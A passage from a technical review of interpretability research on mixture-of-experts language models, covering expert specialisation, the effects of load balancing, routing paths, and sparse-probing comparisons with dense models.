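This result is among the most useful on MoE training for interpretability because it shows that a detail of the training software can determine whether experts specialize by subject. Two models with the same number of experts and the same routing sparsity can differ greatly in how informative their routing records are. But Qiu and colleagues measured specialization mainly by how often the router selected each expert, and acknowledge that they did not validate it more rigorously. An expert that is often selected for mathematics may not be responsible for the model's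 mathematical ability.

### Directions the router learns to ignore

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a possible explanation for what goes wrong in small batches. They write the vector of each token as

$$h_t = \mu + \xi_t$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all the tokens share and $\xi_t$ is what distinguishes token $t$, with an average of zero. The router multiplies this vector by its matrix $R$ to get a score for each expert. When the scores are small, the softmax function is nearly linear, and the contributions of the $\xi_t$ cancel out in the average over tokens. The average probability of expert $i$ is then

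$$\bar{p}_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\left[(R\mu)_i - \text{mean}(R\mu)\right]$$

The router gives every expert an average of $1/N$ only if $(R\mu)_i$ is the same for all experts. Suppose there are four experts and $R\mu$ is (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first expert then averages about 0.29 and the others about 0.24 each. Balancing removes this difference. After that, $\mu$ adds the same amount to every score, so it has no influence on which experts run.

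If the batch is varied, the shared direction $\mu$ contains only what nearly all text has in common, so little is lost when the router ignores it. In a micro-batch of code, $\mu$ also includes the fact that the text is code, so the loss pushes the router to ignore the property an investigator would want to see. Wang and colleagues add that $\mu$ changes from one micro-batch to the next, which may keep the router from finding any informative direction.

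The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and assumes small scores and independent tokens. In real training the language-modelling loss counteracts the effect, so Wang and colleagues expect it to be only partial. They looked for it in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose developers used a balancing loss. Its token vectors became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not, and the router responded less to the direction the vectors shared. They found no such suppression in Trinity Mini or Moonlight 16B, which use bias-based balancing. But Trinity Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and its token vectors didn't become more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress. Testing whether the balancing method explains the difference would require training the same model with each method.

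### Different routers, similar loss

Experiments by Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that developers can't count on getting readable experts just by training for a low loss, because informative routing doesn't always lead to better predictions. Each layer had 1,024 single-neuron experts, and the router picked those whose learned positions were closest to the token's. They built five variants, including one that chose 12 experts at once and another that chose four in each of three rounds, updating the token between rounds. After 15 training runs, the perplexities were all between 33.9 and 34.7, and every pair of variants was statistically equivalent to within about one point. An investigator would see quite different routing records from these models, even though their losses were nearly the same.

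Cruder routers did only slightly worse. One with random expert positions that never changed during training reached 35.0. Another, which assigned experts by a fixed rule based on the token's position in the text, reached 36.0. Its routing record contains no information about content, yet its loss was only about 0.06 higher than that of the best of the 15 runs. That gap matters to developers, since quadrupling the stored parameters lowers loss by about the same amount in Sarkar and colleagues' formula, but it is small compared with the difference in readability.

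A standard linear router did better than all of these, at 32.8, partly because it had five times as many routing parameters. Router design therefore has some effect on the loss. However, the models were tiny and went through the same text about 14 times, and each crude router was tested in a single run. In models with billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues found both greater specialization and lower loss when they balanced load over the whole batch. Lower loss can accompany more readable routing, but a developer who checks only the loss cannot tell whether the experts are readable.

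## What experts in released models respond to

A routing record lists the experts that ran on each token. Researchers disagree about how much it reveals in released models. Some found that the router chooses experts mainly by the token itself, so each token in the vocabulary has its usual experts. Others found that it chooses by subject, with different experts for law and for code. A third account, from 2026, is that each expert handles many narrow, largely unrelated topics. If the router chose only by token, someone using the record to trace a behaviour would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the text.

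### Words and subjects

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examined whether the experts in Mixtral-8x7B specialise by subject and found almost no sign that they do, which surprised the model's developers. The paper counted how many tokens each expert received from different parts of the Pile, a public text collection that separates sources such as ArXiv papers and GitHub code. The counts showed no obvious pattern by topic in the first, middle or last layer, except that a set of mathematics exercises differed slightly. The routing did follow syntax to some extent, and in the higher layers neighbouring tokens went to the same expert significantly more often than chance would predict.

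*OpenMoE* (2024) describes an even simpler pattern in another open model, whose router sent a given token to the same expert regardless of context. These assignments formed very early in training and hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52 to 20 percent and changed the training objective. The developers suggest that only a token's usual expert has learned to handle it, so sending the token elsewhere would raise the loss and training would send it back.

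Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 teams, by contrast, found that text from different domains activated markedly different experts.

Later experiments varied the context and found that the word matters most in the first layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares the experts used by different tokens in programs that a model wrote from the same prompt. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two tokens share divided by the number that either token uses. For example, two tokens that each use eight experts and share four have a similarity of 4/12, or 0.33. The measured similarity was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in layer 14, where it was 14 times the chance level. This means that different words in a similar context share experts in the middle of the model.

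Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick instead kept the word the same and changed its context. They ran "apple" through OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in an everyday context and in a coding context. Both contexts activated mostly the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's router ignored context because the model had not trained for long enough.

A changed context could affect routing without the router responding to meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested for meaning in six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different ones, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". To compare models with different numbers of experts, they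 corrected the overlap for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of experts two tokens have in common, $k$ is the number that run for each token and $N$ is the total. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random sets of 8 have 0.25 experts in common on average. If two tokens have five in common, the score is 4.75/7.75, or 0.61.

In all six models the score was higher when the word kept its sense, but only by a few hundredths, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. A second test kept the sentence and changed the word, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" or with "notable". The closer synonym shared more experts with the original. In both tests the prompt asked the model to define the word, which probably makes its meaning more important than it is in ordinary text. Routing therefore depends partly on meaning, but these experiments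 don't show that meaning is the main influence.

### The router is a linear map

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why both words and subjects affect routing by the simplicity of the router. Its scores for a token with vector $h$ are $Rh$, so the scores of two tokens differ by $R(h_i - h_j)$, and tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. They state this as a bound:

$$\lVert Rh_i - Rh_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\,\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert R\,(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

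The matrix $\Pi_r$ keeps only the $r$ main directions of the vectors in a sample of text. Two tokens' scores can differ by at most the distance between the tokens along these directions, times the router's strongest response to any of these directions, plus a remainder from all the others. The remainder is negligible if the main directions account for nearly all of the vectors. A simpler bound without $\Pi_r$ also holds but is much looser, because the router may respond most strongly to a direction in which real tokens hardly differ.

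Suppose the strongest response is 2, two tokens are 0.1 apart, and the remainder is zero. Their score vectors are at most 0.2 apart, so the gap between any two experts' scores can change by at most $0.2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.28. If the lowest-scoring selected expert for one token leads the next expert by 0.5, the other token gets the same set of experts, but with a lead of 0.1 it may get a different set.

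To check the bound, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick plotted all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layer of five models, with the distance between vectors on one axis and the distance between scores on the other. The points form a triangle that widens as the vectors get further apart. Tokens with similar vectors always have similar scores, while tokens with very different vectors can have similar scores or different ones. The abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the plot supports only "sufficient", because tokens with very different hidden states can also share experts.

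Whole texts with similar average vectors also used similar experts, and the vectors of a web page and a mathematics text were less alike than those of two texts from the same source. Routing can therefore differ between domains such as law and code simply because their texts have different vectors, even if the router has learned nothing about domains. A dense model's vectors can differ in the same way. Recording the routing is easier than analysing the vectors, but explaining why an expert responds to a text still requires knowing what the vectors represent.

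### The same question, different experts

Expert use becomes much harder to predict at a finer level than domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 models' written solutions to 30 questions from one mathematics competition and compared the experts that these solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing, then computed the Jaccard similarity between the sets.

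The sets of experts for solutions to the same question by different models had a similarity of about 0.6. That was no higher than for solutions to different questions by the same model, and far lower than for repeated solutions to one question by one model. A similarity of 0.6 is still considerable, since two sets of 32 experts that similar share 24.

The result shows that an expert set identifies a particular problem poorly, and that who wrote a solution affects the routing about as much as the problem it solves. A search for the experts behind a certain line of reasoning could instead find those behind a certain writing style. Since every question was competition mathematics, the result doesn't count against specialization by subject.

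The routing record also changes between the prompt and the answer. In Ling-mini, pairs of related prompts, such as requests for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them. Once the model began generating answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not show which pairs would diverge.

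The effect was extreme in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the model used nearly identical experts to read an exam question and an unrelated Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, as measured on a single handwritten paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts, whatever the topic, but much more on generated answers, so the removed experts did matter.

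The proposed explanation is that the last layers help predict the next token rather than represent the current one, and gpt-oss-20b starts its answers with much the same tokens every time. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and a model without this style of reasoning showed no comparable effect. An auditor who recorded routing only on prompts would therefore miss experts that become important in the answer.

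### A few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against specialization by subject in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs. They kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and little variation between domains, and called them a standing committee.

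Every layer had a committee of between one and five experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight, compared with 6.25 percent under an even split. In all three models, the top experts in two domains had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87. Committee members often responded to words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms were spread over many other experts.

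These numbers probably don't describe ordinary text. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question unless they specified otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, and in the last layers the vectors may mostly reflect the answer format. Also, one expert in OLMoE's first layer received 21.5 percent of the weight in this test, although OLMoE's developers trained it with a balancing loss that pushes each expert's share towards 1.6 percent over all tokens. That concentration is easier to explain if it occurs at only one position in the prompt.

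Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with a large share of the weight. They take this as evidence that the committees don't depend on the question format. But the committees had mostly different members for the two kinds of text. In the 14 layers listed for both, the committees are identical in only one layer and share no experts in six. Each kind of input may therefore have its own dominant group, but a single group is unlikely to serve every input.

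Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12 percent with layer 2's committee off and to 3 percent with layer 26's off, and in both cases the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. These experts therefore matter for this test, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare the result with switching off other, equally busy experts, so it's unclear how special the committee is.

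In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) also found no clear separation between the inputs that different experts receive. They found 128 directions that describe each expert's inputs, then compared them between experts. In 18 layers from six models, the directions differed about as much between two experts as between different regions of one expert's own inputs. However, the experts weren't interchangeable. When the researchers replaced a token's experts with others that had a similar load, the part of the token's vector that the directions did not capture grew in every layer, by a median of 28 percent.

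### One expert, many unrelated topics

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde propose the superposed specialization hypothesis, that experts specialize in collections of mostly unrelated topics. Text contains far more narrow topics, or micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so some experts must take several. Under the alternative, the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's topics are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

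One argument for this is that topics that rarely occur together, such as anatomy and C preprocessor directives, interfere little when they share neurons. The other is Qiu and colleagues' finding that balancing expert load over small batches splits each subject among many experts.

Neither argument predicts how mixed the experts should be, so Lasy and colleagues measured it in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the vectors into features, 32,768 per layer for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert $i$ they defined a margin

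$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. Suppose the model runs four experts, the four highest scores among the others are 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9, and expert $i$ scores 2.0. Its margin is 0.1, so it runs. If one feature contributes 0.3 to that margin, the expert would not have run without it.

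A feature that helps the expert on every token says little about when it runs. They therefore ranked features by how much more they contribute when the expert runs than when it doesn't:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ runs}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ does not run}\right]$$

Here $c_{if}^{+}$ is the estimated contribution of feature $f$ to the margin, with negative contributions set to zero. They kept the top 20 features for each expert, used a language model to describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

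If each expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would cover about $50(1 - 0.98^{20})$, or 16.6, clusters. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the measured averages were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Experts therefore cover much more than one narrow subject, but their features are more related than a random selection.

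The domain hypothesis allows an expert to cover more than one cluster. Medicine might span three or four of the 50, but eleven is more than that. The method may exaggerate the variety, though, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert. If a feature supports several experts, only one keeps it, and each of the others gets a weaker feature instead.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts received certain sources, such as GitHub, far more often than average. Most experts received each source at or below its share of the whole collection, with little variation. The lack of subject experts found in Mixtral is therefore not limited to models with eight experts per layer.

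The list of features can be turned into a description of the expert. For one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and formal notation, the last syllables of brand names, and electronic components. A second language model used each description to predict whether the expert ran on each passage in a set. The expert ran on 15 percent of the passages. The description's score is the F1 of these predictions, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of the expert's passages that the model finds.

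| How the description is made | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| RouterInterp, from 45 features per expert | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A baseline that always predicts the expert will run would score 0.26, so the token list barely helps on gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions that the language model wrote from whole passages, without the features, scored 0.42, which suggests that separating an expert's topics improves the description. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for experts they describe by task, but half of their test passages were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67.

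Even the better descriptions leave much out. On gpt-oss-20b, about half of RouterInterp's predictions that an expert would run were wrong, and it missed roughly a third of the passages on which the expert did run. An auditor could use such a description to decide which experts to examine first, but it would be unsafe to rule an expert out because its description doesn't mention insecure code.

### Following a token through the layers

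Instead of asking what one expert responds to, an investigator can follow a token through several layers and record the sequence of experts, or path. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that paths are much easier to interpret. Their argument uses the same linearity as the bound above. A router can respond only to certain directions, so any token's vector splits exactly into a part that it reads and a part that it ignores:

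$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

OLMoE's router has 64 rows and its input vectors have 2,048 entries, so at least 1,984 independent directions in the input have no effect on routing. The selected experts still receive the whole vector.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on six models to predict the top-ranked expert from each part. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's expert with about 99 percent accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35 percent. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's expert with 65 to 75 percent accuracy, so successive routers use different information. The researchers also found with probes that language, token identity and position were mainly in the blind part, except near the first and last layers. This agrees with the finding that routing in a model's middle layers depends less on the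 word.

If each layer sorts tokens differently, several layers together can make distinctions that no single layer makes. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths. If all nine sorted tokens the same way, only 32 paths would occur.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with 500 examples of the colon in three roles: before a type in Python code ("a: int"), before a list ("as follows:"), and in times ("09:30"). Although the token was the same, its paths through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed visibly between the three roles. The surrounding text also differed, since one group was code and another was full of numbers. The paths therefore depend on context, but the example can't separate the effect of the colon's role from that of the surrounding text.

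Ye and colleagues then looked at layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words that mean the same thing, and another grouped "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. They describe these groups as representative of thousands, but don't report what share of tokens belongs to such groups.

Their controlled comparison is less favourable to paths than the title suggests. They clustered tokens layer by layer using only the visible part, only the blind part or the whole vector, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95 percent of the groups were interpretable in each case, so using the visible part didn't make the groups more coherent. But ten tokens from a group contained 4.3 different words on average with the visible part, compared with 1.1 with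 the blind part and 1.4 with the whole vector. Clustering by the part that the router reads therefore groups different words by what they have in common, while clustering by the rest mostly groups repetitions of one word.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, found similar specialization in smaller models that they trained themselves. Some paths mostly carried punctuation, others names or verbs such as "said" and "explained". This happened with ordinary routers too. But with 16 experts in each of 24 layers, the entropy of the paths over about 7 million tokens was 22.2 bits, the same as if the tokens were spread evenly over 4.8 million paths. Many paths would therefore carry only one or two tokens, and labeling such a path would be little more than labeling those tokens.

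A model may perform as well with fewer paths. Gu and colleagues also trained a model whose neighbouring layers share a router. After 1.25 percent of training, they identified its 500 most frequent paths and allowed only those from then on. Average accuracy on their benchmarks was 48.9 percent, compared with 48.7 percent without the restriction. A person could inspect 500 paths one by one, but existing models have no such limit.

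### Which disagreements are real

Researchers disagree partly because some start with a kind of text and look for experts that handle it, while others start with an expert and look at all the tokens it receives. Suppose Spanish makes up 1 percent of a model's text and one expert receives Spanish tokens at ten times the average rate. A researcher who starts with Spanish text will consider that expert a specialist, even though 90 percent of its tokens are something else. Lasy and colleagues use this reasoning to reconcile their results with studies that found experts for particular languages or for code. Those studies show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else.

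The models also differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say Mixtral's lack of specialization is probably due to upcycling from a dense model. When Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from the current token alone, the F1 score in layers near the middle or later was 0.56 for OLMoE but only 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b, although both models run an eighth of their experts. The word-based account therefore fits OLMoE better than it fits gpt-oss-20b, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

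Balancing over small batches may have caused some of the mixing in released models, but none of these studies trained the same model under two balancing rules and then counted the topics per expert. If balancing causes most of the mixing, developers can reduce it by changing the training software. But if interference is the main cause, the mixing helps the model fit more into each expert, and removing it would reduce performance somewhat.

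It is also unclear what an expert's topics have in common. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the router may group tokens that need the same processing even when their subjects are unrelated, but they didn't test this. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the order of importance of the neurons inside an expert changes between domains, which is evidence that domains differ in how an expert processes them as well as in routing. An expert that receives tokens from both a medical text and a circuit diagram may therefore process them differently, and the routing record alone wouldn't show the difference.

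## Direct comparisons of MoE and dense models

An expert can receive many unrelated topics and still contain neurons that each respond to only one of them. Finding out whether neurons are less polysemantic in MoE models than in dense models therefore requires running the same test on both, which Herbst and colleagues did with twelve models. They conclude that sparse routing does reduce polysemanticity, and that people can interpret whole experts as units. However, their test favours MoE models in several ways, so the size of the real difference is uncertain.

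### Detecting a concept with a few neurons

The test is k-sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A k-sparse probe is a probe that reads at most $k$ neurons. For a concept such as "this token is in a LaTeX subscript", researchers collect tokens with the concept ($y = 1$) and without it ($y = 0$), and score each neuron $j$ by how much its average activation differs between them:

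$$a_j = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0] \,\right|$$

They keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and train the probe on those alone.

Suppose the test tokens are 40 subscripts, 20 dates and 20 French words. Neuron 1 fires on subscripts and dates, and neuron 2 fires on subscripts and French. A probe on neuron 1 alone flags all 40 subscripts but also the 20 dates, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.8. A probe on both neurons can flag just the tokens on which both fire, for an F1 of 1. A large gap in F1 between a one-neuron probe and a several-neuron probe therefore suggests superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found a case in the Pythia language models. Three neurons each fired on many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens.

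The inference can fail in both directions. A concept such as "living female soccer player" may need three neurons even if each one represents a single feature. Conversely, one neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of non-title tokens to lower the score.

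### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones using 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as being in all capitals. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, balanced between positive and negative examples. In MoE models, they tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it.

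The study trained probes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons on three quarters of the tokens and measured F1 on the rest. It did this for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, then reported the best result for each concept.

With a single neuron, MoE models often came close to their best possible score, while dense models did much worse. This gap appeared in all four categories of concepts and narrowed as $k$ grew. Most comparisons matched models by active parameters, so the MoE models had more parameters in total. To check whether this explained the gap, Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. OLMoE again did better, although OLMo-7B uses several times as many parameters on each token.

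Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, with a routing sparsity of 0.25, scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a routing sparsity of about 0.06. Herbst and colleagues infer that the trend towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic, which is consistent with the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues.

### More experts, more chances

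Reporting the best result favours the model with more units for the probes to choose from. The table shows the number of these units and how many test tokens each would get if the router spread tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Units to choose from | Neurons in each unit | Test tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 layers | 11,008 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 experts | 14,336 | about 310 |
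| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 experts | 1,024 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 6,144 experts | 768 | about 80 |

Small test sets make scores noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates accuracy. If no neuron carried any information and positives and negatives were equally common, the best of 32 layers tested on 1,250 tokens would typically reach an accuracy of about 53 percent. The best of 6,144 experts tested on 80 tokens would reach about 71 percent. The effect is smaller for probes that are already accurate, so luck alone can't produce near-perfect scores. But Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they appear to have chosen the best experts on the same tokens used for the reported scores.

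Models with sparser routing also have more experts, and smaller ones, so we can't tell from a trend across the models whether the ratio itself matters. Mixtral is also weak evidence for the trend, because it is the only model in the study with a ratio above 0.125 and the only one the researchers ran with weights compressed to 8 bits.

### What the router contributes

Testing an expert only on the tokens it receives lets the router do part of the classification. If the router never sends dates to the expert containing neuron 1, the one-neuron probe scores 1 instead of 0.8, although the neuron is the same. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. The comparison is fair in one sense, because that neuron never processes a date when the model runs.

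The filter also removes the subscripts that went to other experts. If only 40 percent of subscripts reach this expert, its neuron can detect at most 40 percent of them, so its F1 over all tokens would be at most 0.57, even with perfect precision. Someone who wanted to find everything the model does with subscripts would have to search several experts. In an appendix, Herbst and colleagues estimate how many experts represent each concept by counting those that score at least 95 percent as high as the best one. This count doesn't measure what share of the concept's tokens those experts receive.

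Filtering can also unbalance the positive and negative examples. If 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert are subscripts, a probe that labels every token a subscript has an F1 of about 0.95. Herbst and colleagues don't describe rebalancing the examples after filtering.

In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) probed models for 20 user preferences, such as a formal style. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and negative examples, so always answering yes scores only 0.5. The MoE models still did better than dense models with similar active parameters, including when the probes used a single neuron. Uneven classes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Islam and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it and chose the best expert by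 its test score.

Neither study describes a control that would separate these effects from the design of the model. One such control would divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as an MoE layer has experts, and give each group its own selection of similar tokens. Selection would explain the gap if the dense groups then scored as high as the experts; otherwise, the evidence that MoE neurons are cleaner would be much stronger.

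### Few pairs differ only in the router

Pairs of released models differ in more than their architecture. Islam and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-3B, a dense model from the previous generation. OLMoE and OLMo-7B come from the same laboratory, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Deconstructing Pre-training* that OLMoE was trained on 5 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.5 trillion. OLMoE's training text also contained more code and mathematics, which could have helped it in the probing study, where 32 of the 58 concepts come from code or LaTeX. This can't explain all of the MoE models' advantage, since they also did better on parts of speech.

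*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation in the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 14 times smaller than in the dense Qwen3.5-27B. This difference may have several causes. The researchers caution that they had only two such pairs and that the training recipes may have differed in unknown ways.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also wrote labels for roughly a thousand experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured an expert's activity on a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream:

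$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

The researchers split 2 million tokens into 32-token snippets and, for each expert, kept the 40 in which its activity peaked highest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, used 20 of these and the tokens that the expert's output most favoured to write a one-sentence label. The same model then judged whether the label fitted 10 other snippets from the 40 and 10 from other experts in the layer. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3 were above 0.9.

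These scores apply only to an expert's strongest outputs. The label and its positive test cases both come from the 40 snippets, which are less than 0.1 percent of the 62,500 in the sample. Labels can score lower when tested on all activations. Islam and colleagues labeled features extracted from fine-tuned models, rather than experts, and their labels had an F1 of 0.81 to 0.88 for the strongest activations but 0.63 to 0.70 over all activations.

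For example, the label for one expert in layer 14 of OLMoE describes the rules and character classes of role-playing games, with an F1 of 0.82. Yet most of the tokens the expert receives are words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its output is strongest where game terms are likely to follow. OLMoE's training spreads tokens across experts, so we would expect this one to run on roughly an eighth of all tokens, far more than could come from texts about games. The label probably describes when the expert has the most influence, but it doesn't describe what the expert does on most of its tokens.

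Other labels are too vague to guide a search. In layer 1 of OLMoE, at least twelve begin with "Mid-word" and then mention proper nouns, technical terms or similar fragments. Some labels are too narrow. An expert in layer 11 completes many kinds of words and file paths, but "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 examples, so Gemini described it as completing abbreviations. Every snippet the scorer matched to this label did belong to the expert, but the scorer missed 70 percent of the expert's snippets.

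Herbst and colleagues also didn't label dense layers, or groups of neurons within them, the way they labeled experts, so the labels provide no comparison to support their claim that experts, unlike dense layers, behave as coherent units.

### Triggers and targets

A label can describe an expert's inputs correctly even if the expert has little effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, Herbst and colleagues randomly chose ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 short texts for each expert from its label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each text had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

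They then used direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an expert's output $v$ adds to the score of the target word $t$:

$$A_{v \to t} = \text{LN}(v) \cdot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the score of $t$, and LN is a linear approximation of the final normalisation step. In most texts, the chosen expert's contribution ranked first, or among the top eight of the 64 experts in its layer.

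A place in the top eight is weak evidence, because only eight experts run on each token and any of them that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. Ranking first is stronger evidence. The control is also weak evidence. On texts written for other experts, the chosen expert did not run in 80 percent of cases, but the average OLMoE expert does not run on 87.5 percent of tokens. The better evidence is that the same experts ran consistently on the texts written for them, which shows that the labels predict routing on new text.

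Direct logit attribution also leaves out the effect of later layers, which can amplify or cancel an expert's output. Another expert may promote the same word, so switching off the first might change little. Herbst and colleagues did not switch off any experts in this test, though they recommend ablations. They advise against using interpretability alone as a safety guarantee and don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They also had too little computing power to test the largest models.

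### Closing brackets

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering whole subjects. Their clearest example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that closes LaTeX brackets, whose label had an F1 of 1.

They supported this conclusion with a measurement that uses no labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the clusters that an expert promotes with the average for its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the bracket expert, it was 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. The tokens that this expert received hardly differed from the layer's average, with scores of 0.01 and 0.07, so the expert is unusual mainly in the tokens it promotes.

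In the late layers generally, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence of narrow tasks, but finer clusters tend to raise the score anyway. If commas and brackets share a cluster, an expert that promotes only brackets looks the same as one that promotes only commas. Splitting the cluster can reveal this difference, and splitting never hides one. Subtracting a baseline for random sampling, as they did, doesn't remove this effect. The high score with 5,000 clusters shows that late experts promote distinctive tokens, but not that each expert has only one task.

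### Which neurons hold facts

Wang, Li and colleagues compared OLMoE and OLMo-7B while the models were still learning. They used 906 factual and linguistic prompts, such as "The capital of France is the city of", and scored each neuron $v$ by how much its output raises the log-probability of the right answer $w$:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

If adding a neuron's output doubles the probability of "Paris", the neuron scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

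Between successive checkpoints of OLMoE, 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons accounted for an average of 49 percent of all increases in importance, compared with 26 percent in the dense model OLMo-7B. The set of most important neurons also changed less in OLMoE. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, the top 1 percent of neurons at successive checkpoints had an average Jaccard similarity of 25 percent in OLMoE and 6 percent in OLMo-7B. A map of important neurons would therefore stay useful for longer in OLMoE as training continued.

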